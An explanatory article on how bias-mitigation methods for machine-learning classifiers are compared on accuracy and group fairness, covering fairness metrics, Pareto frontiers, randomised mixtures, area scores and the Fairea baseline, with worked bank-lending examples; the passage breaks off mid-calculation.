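# Performance-fairness plots: how bias-mitigation methods are compared on accuracy and fairness, and where the comparison misleads

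## Group fairness metrics and the three kinds of bias mitigation

A performance-fairness plot is a chart that compares classifiers, the computer models that sort people or things into classes, by how often each one is right and how differently it treats groups such as men and women. Machine learning researchers use it mainly to judge bias-mitigation methods, which are procedures for making a classifier treat groups more equally. Researchers have proposed hundreds of these methods over 15 years, according to *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard form for documenting them. Most of the methods trade some accuracy for a smaller gap between groups, and the plot is meant to show whether that trade is a good one.

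### The setting and a running example

In binary classification, a model assigns a person one of two labels based on their recorded features. The favourable label is the one the person wants, such as "good credit", and the other is unfavourable. A sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age, divides people into groups, and researchers usually call the group that tends to receive the favourable label privileged. The common mitigation methods and the plots that compare them deal with fairness between groups, rather than individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar predictions.

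Suppose a bank lends to people whom a model predicts to have a high income, and the model accepts 25% of men and 7% of women. Deleting the "sex" column from the data rarely fixes this gap. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) attributes this to redundant encodings, meaning that other features together reveal the attribute.

Measuring the bank's gap requires knowing how often the model was right within each group. The table gives made-up counts for 100 men and 100 women. According to the records, 31 of the men and 11 of the women have a high income.

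| Recorded income and decision | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High income, accepted (true positive) | 20 | 5 |
| High income, rejected (false negative) | 11 | 6 |
| Low income, accepted (false positive) | 5 | 2 |
| Low income, rejected (true negative) | 64 | 87 |

### The metrics

$Y$ is the recorded label, $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label and $A$ is the group, with 1 as the favourable label. The definitions below follow *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which takes the absolute value of each gap, so 0 means parity and a larger number means more bias.

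Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the record:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \Pr[\hat{Y}=Y] = \frac{20+64+5+87}{200} = 0.88.$$

The statistical parity difference (SPD) compares how often each group receives the favourable prediction, whatever its members' recorded labels:

$$\text{SPD} = |\Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{women}] - \Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{men}]| = |0.07-0.25| = 0.18.$$

When this gap is zero, the classifier satisfies statistical parity, or demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues, building on work by Dwork and others, objected that a bank could satisfy it by lending to qualified men and randomly chosen women, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group.

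Their alternative looks only at people who share the same recorded label. The true positive rate is the share of high-income people whom the model accepts, 20 of 31 men and 5 of 11 women. The equal opportunity difference (EOD) is the gap between those rates:

$$\text{EOD} = |\Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{women}, Y=1] - \Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{men}, Y=1]| = |0.455-0.645| = 0.19.$$

The false positive rate is the share of low-income people whom the model accepts, 5 of 69 men and 2 of 89 women. Equalized odds is the condition that both rates are equal across groups. The average odds difference (AOD) measures how far a classifier falls short of it, by averaging the two gaps:

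$$\text{AOD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.022-0.072| + |0.455-0.645|\right) = 0.12.$$

Finally, the error rate difference (ERD) compares how often the model is wrong about each group:

$$\text{ERD} = |\Pr[\hat{Y}\neq Y \mid \text{women}] - \Pr[\hat{Y}\neq Y \mid \text{men}]| = |0.08-0.16| = 0.08.$$

The model makes twice as many mistakes about men as about women, even though men get far more of the loans. Because ERD is an absolute value, a reader who sees an ERD of 0.08 on a chart cannot tell which group has the higher error rate.

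These metrics can also pull against each other. A group's acceptance rate is its true positive rate times the share of its members with high income, plus its false positive rate times the share without. Imagine a classifier that meets equalized odds exactly, with a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$ common to both groups. Its acceptance rates still differ by

$$(t-f)(0.31-0.11) = 0.20\,(t-f).$$

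With $t=0.60$ and $f=0.05$, the SPD is 0.11. It reaches zero only if $t=f$, which means the model accepts high earners and low earners equally often and so has learned nothing about income. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis (Ferrara, 2026), restates a better-known result of the same kind. When the share of favourable labels differs between groups, no classifier can satisfy equalized odds and also make equally trustworthy predictions for each group, except in special cases. Anyone drawing a performance-fairness plot therefore has to choose a definition of fairness for the horizontal axis, and a method can look good under one definition and poor under another.

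### Three places to intervene

Researchers sort mitigation methods by the stage at which they act: on the training data (pre-processing), during training (in-processing) or on a finished model's output (post-processing). *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys 341 publications, of which 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing. Some papers combine stages and are counted more than once.

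**Pre-processing.** Reweighing (also spelled "reweighting") gives each training example a weight so that group and label are independent in the weighted data. The weight for each combination of group and label is its expected frequency if the two were independent, divided by its observed frequency. In the bank's data, 21% of the 200 people have a high income and half are women, so independence would put 10.5% of people in the "high-income woman" cell. The observed figure is 5.5%, so each of those 11 women gets a weight of about 1.9. High-income men get a weight of about 0.68. After weighting, both groups have a high-income share of 21%. In *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination* (2012), Kamiran and Calders stressed that reweighing does not change anyone's label. The method needs training data that records each person's group and a learning algorithm that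 accepts weights. If the algorithm does not accept weights, one can draw a new sample in proportion to them instead.

Learned fair representations (LFR) replaces the features themselves. It maps each person to a new description that hides group membership while keeping as much other information as possible, and a classifier then trains on the new descriptions. LFR also needs the features, labels and groups of the training data, but it works with any kind of classifier. The weakness of both approaches is that they change the data but don't constrain what the classifier learns from it. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found that classifiers trained on pre-processed data still showed substantial unfairness.

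The simplest **in-processing** methods add a fairness penalty to the quantity that training minimises, so that both errors and unequal treatment increase it. The prejudice remover, an early example, penalises the mutual information between the prediction and the group, which measures how much knowing one helps to predict the other. Users can add a penalty only if they can change the training objective. The version of the prejudice remover in AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, works only with logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability.

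Adversarial training replaces the fixed penalty with a second model. While the classifier learns to predict the label, an adversary learns to predict the person's group from the classifier's output, and each update pushes the classifier towards outputs that make the group harder to predict. The method aims at statistical parity if the adversary receives only the output, and at equalized odds if it also receives the true label. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, showed the effect on artificial data in which a group variable $r$, either 0 or 1, raised both the outcome and a noisy measurement $u$. Ordinary logistic regression scored people by roughly $0.7u+0.7r$. With an adversary enforcing parity, the score became roughly $0.6u-0.6r$ plus a constant. The model had learned to subtract the advantage that group membership gave to the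 measurement, which required having the group as an input. Adversarial training needs the group labels and a classifier that learns by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used for neural networks. It can be hard to get the two models to converge.

The exponentiated gradient reduction, from Agarwal and colleagues, treats the learning algorithm as a black box. In each round, it raises the penalty on whichever fairness constraint the current solution violates, converts these penalties into penalties for accepting or rejecting each training example, and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find the classifier with the lowest total penalty. The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of the classifiers from the rounds at random for each prediction. The method needs group membership during training but not when it makes predictions. The user can set how large a fairness gap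 to tolerate, so the method can produce a series of classifiers, from strict to lenient.

**Post-processing.** Group-specific thresholding applies a separate cut-off for each group to a trained model's score, here the estimated probability of a high income. To bring its EOD close to zero, the bank could lower the cut-off for women until it accepted 7 of the 11 high-income women, or 64%, against 65% of the high-income men. Hardt and colleagues showed that one fixed cut-off per group is enough to equalize true positive rates, but equalized odds may require random decisions for people whose scores fall between two cut-offs for their group. Their procedure leaves the features and training process unchanged, but it needs the scores, a labelled sample for setting the cut-offs, and each applicant's group at the moment of decision.

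Reject-option classification acts only on cases near the decision boundary, where the model is least sure. It gives the favourable label to members of the unprivileged group and the unfavourable label to members of the privileged one. It too needs a score and the person's group at decision time. The group may not be available then, as Agarwal and colleagues pointed out, and this can rule out post-processing altogether.

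Ferrara sums up the usual view of the three families: pre-processing works with any model but guarantees little about the final accuracy, in-processing typically gives the best trade-off but depends on a particular model architecture, and post-processing avoids retraining but can damage the quality of a model's output. Not all in-processing methods depend on a particular architecture, though. The prejudice remover does, but the exponentiated gradient reduction works with any learner that can handle costs or weights. A fair comparison also has to test the claim that in-processing typically gives the best trade-off.

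Such a comparison also has to account for the fairness definition each method was designed to meet. According to Defrance and colleagues, LFR, the prejudice remover and the AIF360 version of adversarial training all target statistical parity, whereas the reduction lets the user choose among several definitions. If a chart has EOD on its horizontal axis, the first three are compared on a gap they were not designed to close.

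### Why a smaller gap can cost accuracy

A classifier that gets every label right violates statistical parity whenever the recorded label is more common in one group than in the other. The Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, is used throughout this field to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Chen and colleagues report that it labels 31% of men and 11% of women "high income", the same shares used in the bank example. A perfect classifier on this dataset would therefore have an SPD of 0.20.

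The price of parity follows from a little arithmetic. If a model accepts a share $r$ of a group in which the records mark a share $p$ as high earners, it must be wrong about at least $|r-p|$ of that group. When $r$ is larger, the surplus acceptances are errors, and when $r$ is smaller, some high earners miss out. Parity imposes the same $r$ on both groups, so with equal numbers of men and women the overall error is at least

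$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|r-0.31|+|r-0.11|\right) \geq 0.10.$$

Even with access to everyone's true income, a model could not exceed 90% accuracy at exact parity. This maximum accuracy depends on the sizes of the groups. If women made up a third of the population, the smallest possible error would be a third of 0.20, or about 7%.

The bank's model, at 88% accuracy, is already below that ceiling, so the ceiling alone does not require any loss of accuracy. The loss comes from changing decisions about people near the cut-off. A model designed for accuracy accepts people whose estimated chance of a high income is above one half. To narrow the SPD, the bank has to accept some women below that cut-off or reject some men above it. If the estimates are sound, each such change is more likely to create an error than to correct one. A model with poor estimates or a badly placed cut-off may improve on both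 accuracy and SPD.

Equalized odds conflicts less with accuracy in principle, because a perfect classifier always satisfies it. Enforcing it reduces accuracy only to the extent that the model makes errors and those errors fall unevenly across groups. In every case, the accuracy loss is measured against the recorded labels, which may themselves be biased.

Since some loss of accuracy is normal, a smaller gap is weak evidence that a method works. If the bank rejected all 200 applicants, SPD, EOD and AOD would all drop to zero, and accuracy would fall only from 88% to 79%, because 158 of the 200 have a low income on record. Suppose a real mitigation method cuts the SPD from 0.18 to 0.06 while accuracy falls from 88% to 84%. If the two changes are reported separately, as Chen and colleagues complain they often are, a reader can't tell whether the method found a fairer way to distinguish between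 applicants or merely made the model worse for everyone. A comparison therefore has to test whether the method reduced bias by more than simply giving up the same amount of accuracy would have.

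## How a performance-fairness plot is drawn and read

A point on a performance-fairness plot summarizes a classifier's predictions for people whose records were not used to train it. Researchers split a dataset into a training set, a test set and usually a validation set for choosing settings. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) gives 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing as a typical split. The classifier learns from the training set and predicts a label for everyone in the test set. Researchers then count the right and wrong predictions in each group and use the counts to compute one performance metric and one fairness violation, which are the point's coordinates.

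If the bank's 200 applicants were a test set, the original model would be plotted at an SPD of 0.18 and an accuracy of 0.88. With EOD on the horizontal axis, the same predictions would put it at 0.19, and with ERD at 0.08. The vertical position also depends on the metric. Balanced accuracy, which Oldfield and colleagues use, is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of low-income people whom the model rejects). The bank's model scores 0.78 on it. Rejecting everyone would lower plain accuracy by 9 points but balanced accuracy by 28, so this useless policy looks much worse on a plot that uses balanced accuracy.

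Papers also differ in how they orient the plot. *FairRF* (d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues, 2026) puts SPD on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, so the upper left corner is best. *FedFACT* (2025) puts accuracy on the horizontal axis and a fairness score on the vertical, so the upper right is best. In *FairContrast* (2025), the bottom right is best. *FairPOT* (2025) measures performance by AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

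### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

Suppose the bank tests its original model and four mitigated classifiers. The numbers are invented, and Q is the method from the end of the previous section.

| Classifier | SPD | Accuracy | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.18 | 0.88 | none |
| P | 0.10 | 0.87 | none |
| Q | 0.06 | 0.84 | none |
| R | 0.10 | 0.85 | P |
| S | 0.14 | 0.83 | P, Q, R |

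One classifier dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. P dominates R because it is more accurate and has the same SPD. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, because P is three points more accurate but Q's SPD is 0.04 smaller. Whether the smaller gap is worth three points of accuracy depends on how much wrong decisions and unequal lending harm the people involved, which the plot does not show.

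The Pareto frontier is the set of classifiers that no other available classifier dominates. Here it consists of the original model, P and Q. A classifier off the frontier can still be more accurate or fairer than some classifiers on it. R, for instance, is more accurate than Q. It is off the frontier only because P dominates it, and would be on the frontier if nobody had trained P.

The plot is most useful for judging a classifier like S. Compared with the original model alone, S looks like a fairness improvement that lowers accuracy by five points. Compared with P, it looks like a poor choice, because P narrows the gap by twice as much while losing only one point of accuracy.

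A classifier can be on the frontier and still be useless. One that rejects everyone would also be on this frontier, with an SPD of 0 and an accuracy of 0.79, and only another classifier with no gap could dominate it. Degenerate solutions like this occur in practice. When Oldfield and colleagues applied learned fair representations to the German Credit dataset, all 1,000 people in the processed data had the label "good credit risk", so the statistical parity gap in the labels was zero.

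Researchers can build a frontier from thousands of candidates. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) tried all 10,000 combinations of 100 cut-offs for each of two groups in the Adult data, and kept those that no other combination dominated on a test set of 40,222 people. The resulting frontier dominated the one from a training-time method by Liu and Vicente, meaning that it lay above or to the left of the other curve throughout.

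### Why some methods give a point and others a curve

Reweighing puts a single point on the plot. Its weights come from a formula with nothing to adjust, so one training set and one learning algorithm produce one classifier. A fairness penalty, by contrast, has a weight, usually written $\lambda$, and training minimises

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \times \text{unfairness}.$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the original model. Retraining at increasingly large values of $\lambda$ gives a series of points that usually runs down and to the left. With the exponentiated gradient reduction, the user instead adjusts the tolerated gap, or slack. If a model outputs scores, the user can also move its decision threshold without retraining.

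Whether a method produces one point or a set of points depends partly on how people use it. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) note in *Fair Enough* that researchers can choose to rebalance training data only partially, which gives a pre-processing method an adjustable setting. The number of points also depends on how much of a system's output a tester can see. Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework*, distinguish systems that return only yes-or-no decisions from systems that return scores. An outside tester can plot one point for the first kind and a set of points for the second.

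Two curves can't be meaningfully compared setting by setting, because the settings have no common scale. One penalty might measure the gap in predicted probabilities and another its square, so $\lambda=1$ can have a strong effect in one method and a negligible effect in the other. Even a setting expressed as a fairness violation can differ from the model's actual violation. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, ran the exponentiated gradient reduction at 16 tolerances between 100 and 0.001. A gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so the seven loosest tolerances should have had no effect. A model that meets a strict tolerance on the training data may still exceed it on new people.

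Methods are best compared on accuracy at the same achieved violation. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) does this for a form of individual fairness, where a violation is a person whose prediction differs too much from those of similar people. An existing method, SenSeI, left violations for 19.4% of test individuals on the Adult data, with a balanced accuracy of 71.0%. Zhao and Ng chose $\lambda$ for the other penalties so that each came as close as possible to SenSeI's violation rate. One version of their penalty left violations for 17.7%, with a balanced accuracy of 73.5%, so it did better than SenSeI on both measures. It had almost no advantage over an older penalty on differences between pairs of people, which left violations for 18.0% and was less than a tenth of a point behind on balanced accuracy.

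Zhao and Ng also found that a larger $\lambda$ did not always produce fewer violations. They treat each series of results as a set of attainable points rather than an ordered path, and Han and colleagues likewise recommend looking at the frontier instead of the settings that produced it. For example, the $\lambda=5$ model can be discarded if the $\lambda=2$ model dominates it.

### A curve without any mitigation

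A bank can trace a curve by varying the single cut-off it applies to everybody. The next table shows this with invented counts that match the original model at a cut-off of 0.5. As before, 31 of the 100 men and 11 of the 100 women have a high income on record.

| Shared cut-off | Men accepted (high income) | Women accepted (high income) | SPD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 (26) | 15 (8) | 0.25 | 0.855 |
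| 0.5 | 25 (20) | 7 (5) | 0.18 | 0.880 |
| 0.7 | 14 (13) | 3 (3) | 0.11 | 0.865 |
| 0.9 | 5 (5) | 1 (1) | 0.04 | 0.820 |
| reject all | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.790 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces the SPD by more than a third and lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. This change doesn't take sex into account or correct any bias. The gap shrinks because the bank lends to fewer people, including fewer women. Lowering the cut-off far enough would also close the gap, because the bank would accept everyone, but accuracy would be only 0.21.

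A mitigation method that cannot beat this curve achieves no more than a stricter lending policy would. The cut-off of 0.7 is better than S on both accuracy and fairness. P, with an SPD of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.87, is slightly better than that cut-off on both.

Oldfield and colleagues built threshold curves into FairPrep, their tool for comparing pre-processing methods. It varies a shared threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 and records balanced accuracy and several fairness metrics at each step. Their charts put the threshold on the horizontal axis and draw performance and fairness as separate lines. A reader would turn one into a performance-fairness plot by plotting performance against fairness, with one point for each threshold.

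For logistic regression on the Adult data, they found that the fairness metrics varied widely as the threshold moved. After reweighing, most metrics stayed closer to parity across the range, and balanced accuracy was about the same. This is decent evidence that reweighing helped, but the comparison is made at equal thresholds. Reweighing changes the scores, so a threshold of 0.3 may accept many more people from one model than from the other, and the table above shows how much a change in the acceptance rate alone can move the SPD. Plotting a curve of balanced accuracy against the violation for each model would remove the problem.

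### Choosing at random between two classifiers

R, with an SPD of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.85, is harder to judge against the shared cut-offs. Neither the cut-off of 0.7 nor the cut-off of 0.9 dominates it, but a random mixture of the two does.

Suppose the bank has two classifiers with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be their signed gaps, meaning the women's acceptance rate minus the men's, without the absolute value. For each applicant, the bank uses classifier 1 with probability $w$ and classifier 2 with probability $1-w$, regardless of who the applicant is. An applicant's chance of a correct decision is then a weighted average of the chances under the two classifiers, and averaging over everyone gives

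$$a = w\,a_1 + (1-w)\,a_2.$$

Each group's acceptance rate is a weighted average in the same way. Subtracting the men's rate from the women's gives

$$d = w\,d_1 + (1-w)\,d_2.$$

Both coordinates use the same weights, so the point $(d, a)$ lies on the straight segment between $(d_1, a_1)$ and $(d_2, a_2)$. It is at $(d_1, a_1)$ when $w=1$, at $(d_2, a_2)$ when $w=0$, and halfway between them when $w=\tfrac{1}{2}$. The argument also works for true positive rates, false positive rates and error rates, because each is an average over a fixed set of people.

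Most plots show the size of the gap without its sign. For any two numbers,

$$|w\,d_1 + (1-w)\,d_2| \;\leq\; w\,|d_1| + (1-w)\,|d_2|.$$

The right-hand side is the segment's horizontal position on a plot of absolute gaps, and the left-hand side is the mixture's. If both classifiers favour the same group, the two sides are equal and the mixture is on the segment. If they favour opposite groups, their gaps partly cancel and the mixture lies to the left of the segment, which is the better side. AOD is the average of two absolute gaps, so the inequality applies to each gap and therefore to AOD.

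Both shared cut-offs favour men. Using 0.7 for a random 80% of applicants and 0.9 for the rest gives

$$\text{SPD} = 0.8(0.11)+0.2(0.04) = 0.096, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 0.8(0.865)+0.2(0.82) = 0.856.$$

This is better than R on both axes, so R also fails to beat the policy of simply lending less. Q passes the same test, with an accuracy of 0.84 compared with about 0.833 for a mixture with the same SPD of 0.06.

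The original model has a signed gap of $-0.18$, and a heavily corrected model with an accuracy of 0.80 accepts women 6 points more often than men, a signed gap of $0.06$. Using the original model for a quarter of applicants and the corrected model for the rest cancels the gaps, since $0.25(-0.18)+0.75(0.06)=0$, and gives an accuracy of 0.82. A straight line between the two models on the plot of absolute gaps would have put this mixture at an SPD of 0.09.

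These results describe the average over many random draws, and a single round of 200 decisions will vary around them. They do not hold for some metrics, such as precision and ratios of acceptance rates. Precision is the share of accepted people who have a high income, so it is calculated over a group that changes with the classifier rather than over a fixed set.

The mixing result justifies joining two dots on a plot with a straight line, and Xian and colleagues interpolate between neighbouring classifiers when they draw their curves. A user who is willing to randomise between the two classifiers can reach any point on the line. Other users have only the dots, and retraining at a setting in between may produce a model above or below the line.

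### Reducing a curve to one number

Two methods' curves often cross, and then neither method is better overall. Researchers can still rank the methods in several ways, but each way depends on a judgement about which part of the plot matters.

The simplest way to compare methods is to pick one model from each and measure its distance to an ideal point. If that point is perfect accuracy with no gap, P is 0.164 away and Q is 0.171 away, so P ranks higher. But no model can exceed 90% accuracy at exact statistical parity in the bank's population. If we therefore move the ideal point to 90% accuracy, the distances become 0.104 for P and 0.085 for Q, and Q ranks higher.

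The ranking of methods also depends on the rule for picking each method's model. Han and colleagues compared four methods for removing bias from a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. They picked a model for each method under seven different rules, such as the highest accuracy, the best fairness, or the best fairness within five points of the original performance, and scored each model by its distance to the ideal point. Each method came first under at least one rule.

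To avoid picking a model, they proposed measuring the area under the whole trade-off curve. Xian and colleagues use a version with explicit settings. Let $T(u)$ be the accuracy of the curve at violation $u$, let $b$ be the accuracy of always predicting the commonest label, and let $v$ be a cut-off beyond which violations do not count. Their score is

$$\frac{\int_0^v (v-u)^{\gamma}\,\max(0,\,T(u)-b)\,du}{\int_0^v (v-u)^{\gamma}\,(1-b)\,du}.$$

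A score of 0 means the curve never beats the constant prediction, and 1 means perfect accuracy with no gap. With $\gamma=0$, the score is the plain area above the line at height $b$. Xian and colleagues set $\gamma=1$, which gives more weight to small violations. They did this because the calculation extends each curve to the right at the height of its most accurate model, so a method can have a large plain area from accuracy alone and still do badly where the gap is small.

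Two hypothetical straight-line curves show how much these choices matter. As the violation increases from 0 to 0.20, accuracy rises from 0.83 to 0.85 on the flat curve and from 0.80 to 0.88 on the steep one. The curves cross at a violation of 0.10. Both average an accuracy of 0.84, so with $b=0.79$ and $v=0.20$ they have the same plain area, and both score 0.24.

| | Flat curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|
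| Accuracy at a violation of 0.04 | 0.834 | 0.816 |
| Accuracy at a violation of 0.18 | 0.848 | 0.872 |
| Plain area, $v=0.20$ | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Weighted area ($\gamma=1$), $v=0.20$ | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Plain area, $v=0.30$ | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A bank that must keep its SPD at 0.04 should choose the flat curve, and one that can tolerate 0.18 should choose the steep curve. The two curves tie on plain area, but the flat curve scores higher if $\gamma=1$, and the steep curve scores higher if the range is extended to 0.30. On Han and colleagues' area score, one adversarial method gets 44.5 and another gets 44.0, but their curves cross, so the better choice still depends on the level of fairness a user needs. Han and colleagues also suggest a partial area, limited to the region a user would accept, which helps if the user can specify that region. Fairea, which measures methods against random replacement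 of predictions, has its own area score.

Hypervolume, a similar measure from multi-objective optimisation, is the area covered by the rectangles that stretch from each frontier point to a chosen reference point in the corner of the plot where performance and fairness are both worst. Özbulak and colleagues recommend it because it reflects both how good the points are and how widely they spread, and it extends to several fairness metrics at once. Like the other areas, it depends on the point it is measured from.

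Another common way to summarize the comparison is to pool the results of all methods, find the joint frontier and count how many of its points come from each method. d'Alosio and colleagues did this for their own method, FairRF, and five established ones. With SPD as the fairness metric, reweighing combined with logistic regression had the most frontier points. With AOD, a post-processing method for equalized odds combined with a random forest had the most, and with EOD no method clearly led.

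A count doesn't show where the points are. Ten nearly identical models can outscore the only model with a small gap, and a method that submits more models has more chances to score. Özbulak and colleagues therefore use counts only to break ties. When d'Alosio and colleagues compared FairRF, which returns many solutions, with methods that return one, they removed the advantage of submitting more by averaging FairRF's solutions within each run. By the mixing result, a user could do at least as well as this average of accuracy and SPD by picking one of the solutions at random for each decision. The average is therefore attainable, but it understates FairRF, because the method is designed to let the user choose a solution.

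*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) runs each method at a range of strengths, sets a limit on the fairness violation, and reports the best performance each method achieves within that limit, instead of combining performance and fairness into a single score. On a plot, this is each method's highest point on or to the left of a vertical line at the limit.

One of their tests uses models that predict whether people have public health coverage, and checks acceptance rates separately by sex, age and race. An unmitigated model was 78.8% accurate. When the limit allowed any group's rate to differ from the overall rate by up to half, eight of the ten methods had accuracies between 78.6% and 78.9%. When the limit was a tenth, only two methods could meet it, however strongly they were applied. Group-specific thresholding did so with 77.5% accuracy and exponentiated gradient reduction with 49.6%.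 An average over the whole range would have hidden that most of the methods could not meet a strict limit.

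## The baseline made by replacing predictions at random

Area scores and fairness limits rank methods against each other, so even the top-ranked method may be no better than a crude one. In *Fairea*, Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a baseline that doesn't depend on which methods a study includes. They replace a growing random share of the original model's predictions with the same answer, and record how accuracy and the gap between groups fall together. Because random replacement is so easy, a mitigation method that loses more accuracy for the same reduction in the gap has little to offer.

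The bank's original model accepts 25 of the 100 men and 7 of the 100 women. Suppose the bank draws half of the 200 applicants at random and rejects everyone it draws. The model had already rejected most of them, so nothing changes for them. On average, 16 of the 32 accepted applicants are now rejected, and the acceptance rates fall to 12.5% for men and 3.5% for women. The SPD drops from 0.18 to 0.09.

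Of the 32 accepted applicants, 25 have a high income and 7 do not, so the lottery creates 12.5 new errors on average and corrects 3.5. Accuracy drops from 88% to 83.5%. The bank has halved its gap without making any new loans to women, and it used no information from the applications to choose whom to reject.

### The procedure

Fairea needs the original model's predictions, the recorded labels and each person's group. It runs as follows.

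1. Split the dataset at random into a training set and a test set, train the original model, and record its predictions on the test set.
2. Pick 10% of those predictions at random and replace each one with the majority class, which is the commonest label in the data.
3. Calculate the accuracy and the fairness violation of the altered predictions.
4. Do the same for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, starting from the original predictions each time.
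5. Repeat the random replacement many times at each percentage, and repeat the whole process on new splits of the data.
6. Average the results at each percentage, plot the averages, and join them up, beginning with the original model at 0%.

The percentage in steps 2 and 4 is the mutation degree. It is higher than the share of decisions that change, because many of the replaced predictions already matched the majority class. At a mutation degree of 10%, the bank reverses about 3 of its 200 decisions.

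Chen and colleagues used Fairea to compare 17 mitigation methods. They trained each original model 50 times on different splits and repeated the replacement 50 times at each degree, so each point on a line averages 2,500 altered sets of predictions. They built a separate line for every combination of the eight tasks, seven learning algorithms and 20 pairs of metrics, which makes 1,120 lines. The lines have to be separate because each starts at a particular original model. A random forest and a logistic regression trained on the same data start from different points, so the same accuracy and SPD can lie above one model's line and below the other's.

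For methods that act during training, the natural starting point is the same kind of model without the mitigation. Hort's *Fairea* code repository, published with the paper, contains separate results for the prejudice remover and adversarial training, each at a range of strengths. It also contains lines made by overwriting the unmitigated model's predictions. Each strength is a separate point on the plot, so a method can be above the line at a mild setting and below it at a strict one.

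### Why the line ends at a gap of zero

Any model that gives everyone the same answer, such as a bank's model that rejects every applicant, has an SPD, EOD and AOD of 0, because the rates these metrics compare are all 0 or all 1 in both groups.

Chen and colleagues explain the effect slightly differently, writing that fairness improves because predictive performance becomes equally worse in the two groups. This is not quite right for accuracy. If the bank rejects everyone, its predictions are correct for 69% of the men and 89% of the women, because fewer of the women have a high income on record. The two groups have the same rate of favourable predictions but can still have different error rates, so the argument holds for SPD, EOD and AOD but not for ERD.

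### Deriving the line

Replacing a random share of predictions amounts to choosing at random between the original model and a constant answer, so the mixing result from the previous section gives the line. Let $a_0$ be the original model's accuracy, $m$ the mutation degree written as a fraction, and $q$ the share of people whose recorded label is the majority class, which is also the accuracy of the constant answer. The expected accuracy is

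$$a(m) = (1-m)\,a_0 + m\,q.$$

The constant answer adds nothing to the gap, whether it is a rejection or an acceptance. If $d_0$ is the original violation on SPD, EOD or AOD, the violation after replacement is therefore

$$d(m) = (1-m)\,d_0.$$

Eliminating $m$ from the two equations gives accuracy as a function of the violation:

$$a = q + \frac{a_0 - q}{d_0}\,d.$$

The fraction is the accuracy lost for each unit of gap removed along the line. It is small when the original model is only slightly more accurate than the constant answer. Chen and colleagues used the Bank Marketing dataset, which records which clients of a Portuguese bank signed up for a deposit. The most common label covers 87.3% of the people in it. A model with 90% accuracy on that dataset could close its whole gap by having every prediction replaced with that label, and it would lose 2.7 points of accuracy. A mitigation method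 that closes the gap would have to lose less than that to beat the baseline.

The same factor applies when there are more than two groups. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) applied Fairea to subgroups defined by two attributes at once, such as non-white women, and measured SPD as the difference between the highest and lowest subgroup acceptance rates. In the paper's illustration, four subgroups have rates of 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, so the SPD is 0.30. Replacing half of the predictions with rejections would lower the rates to 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and replacing half with acceptances would raise them to 75%, 70%, 65% and 60%. Either replacement would halve the SPD to 0.15.

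With accuracy on the vertical axis, the baseline is a straight line determined by its two end points, and the thousands of random replacements only approximate what the formula already gives. Some other performance metrics produce a curved baseline, so their intermediate points matter. One is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for predictions no better than chance. The bank's model has an MCC of 0.61. Replacing half of its predictions with rejections halves the SPD but leaves an MCC of about 0.41, well above the 0.31 that a straight line between the end points would give. Using that line as the baseline would therefore set too low a standard.

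Other metrics produce no usable baseline. The bank's model correctly rejects 151 of the 158 low-income applicants, or 96%, and rejecting everyone raises this to 100%. If the vertical axis showed this percentage, random replacement would improve both performance and fairness, leaving no trade-off for a mitigation method to beat. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped the six of their 11 performance metrics that describe only one class. They kept accuracy, MCC, and versions of precision, recall and F1-score (which combines precision and recall) that average over the two classes.

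### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a model trained on the Adult data has an accuracy of 85% and an SPD of 0.18. The majority share is 75.2%, which Chen and colleagues report as the share of people in their version of the dataset with an income of $50,000 or less. The formulas give the following line.

| Mutation degree | Accuracy | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (original model) | 85.0% | 0.180 |
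| 20% | 83.0% | 0.144 |
| 40% | 81.1% | 0.108 |
| 60% | 79.1% | 0.072 |
| 80% | 77.2% | 0.036 |
| 100% | 75.2% | 0.000 |

A mitigation method, M, reaches an accuracy of 83% and an SPD of 0.10. To compare it with the line at equal accuracy, solve $0.85 - 0.098m = 0.83$, which gives $m = 0.204$. At that mutation degree the SPD is

$$(1-0.204)\times 0.18 = 0.143,$$

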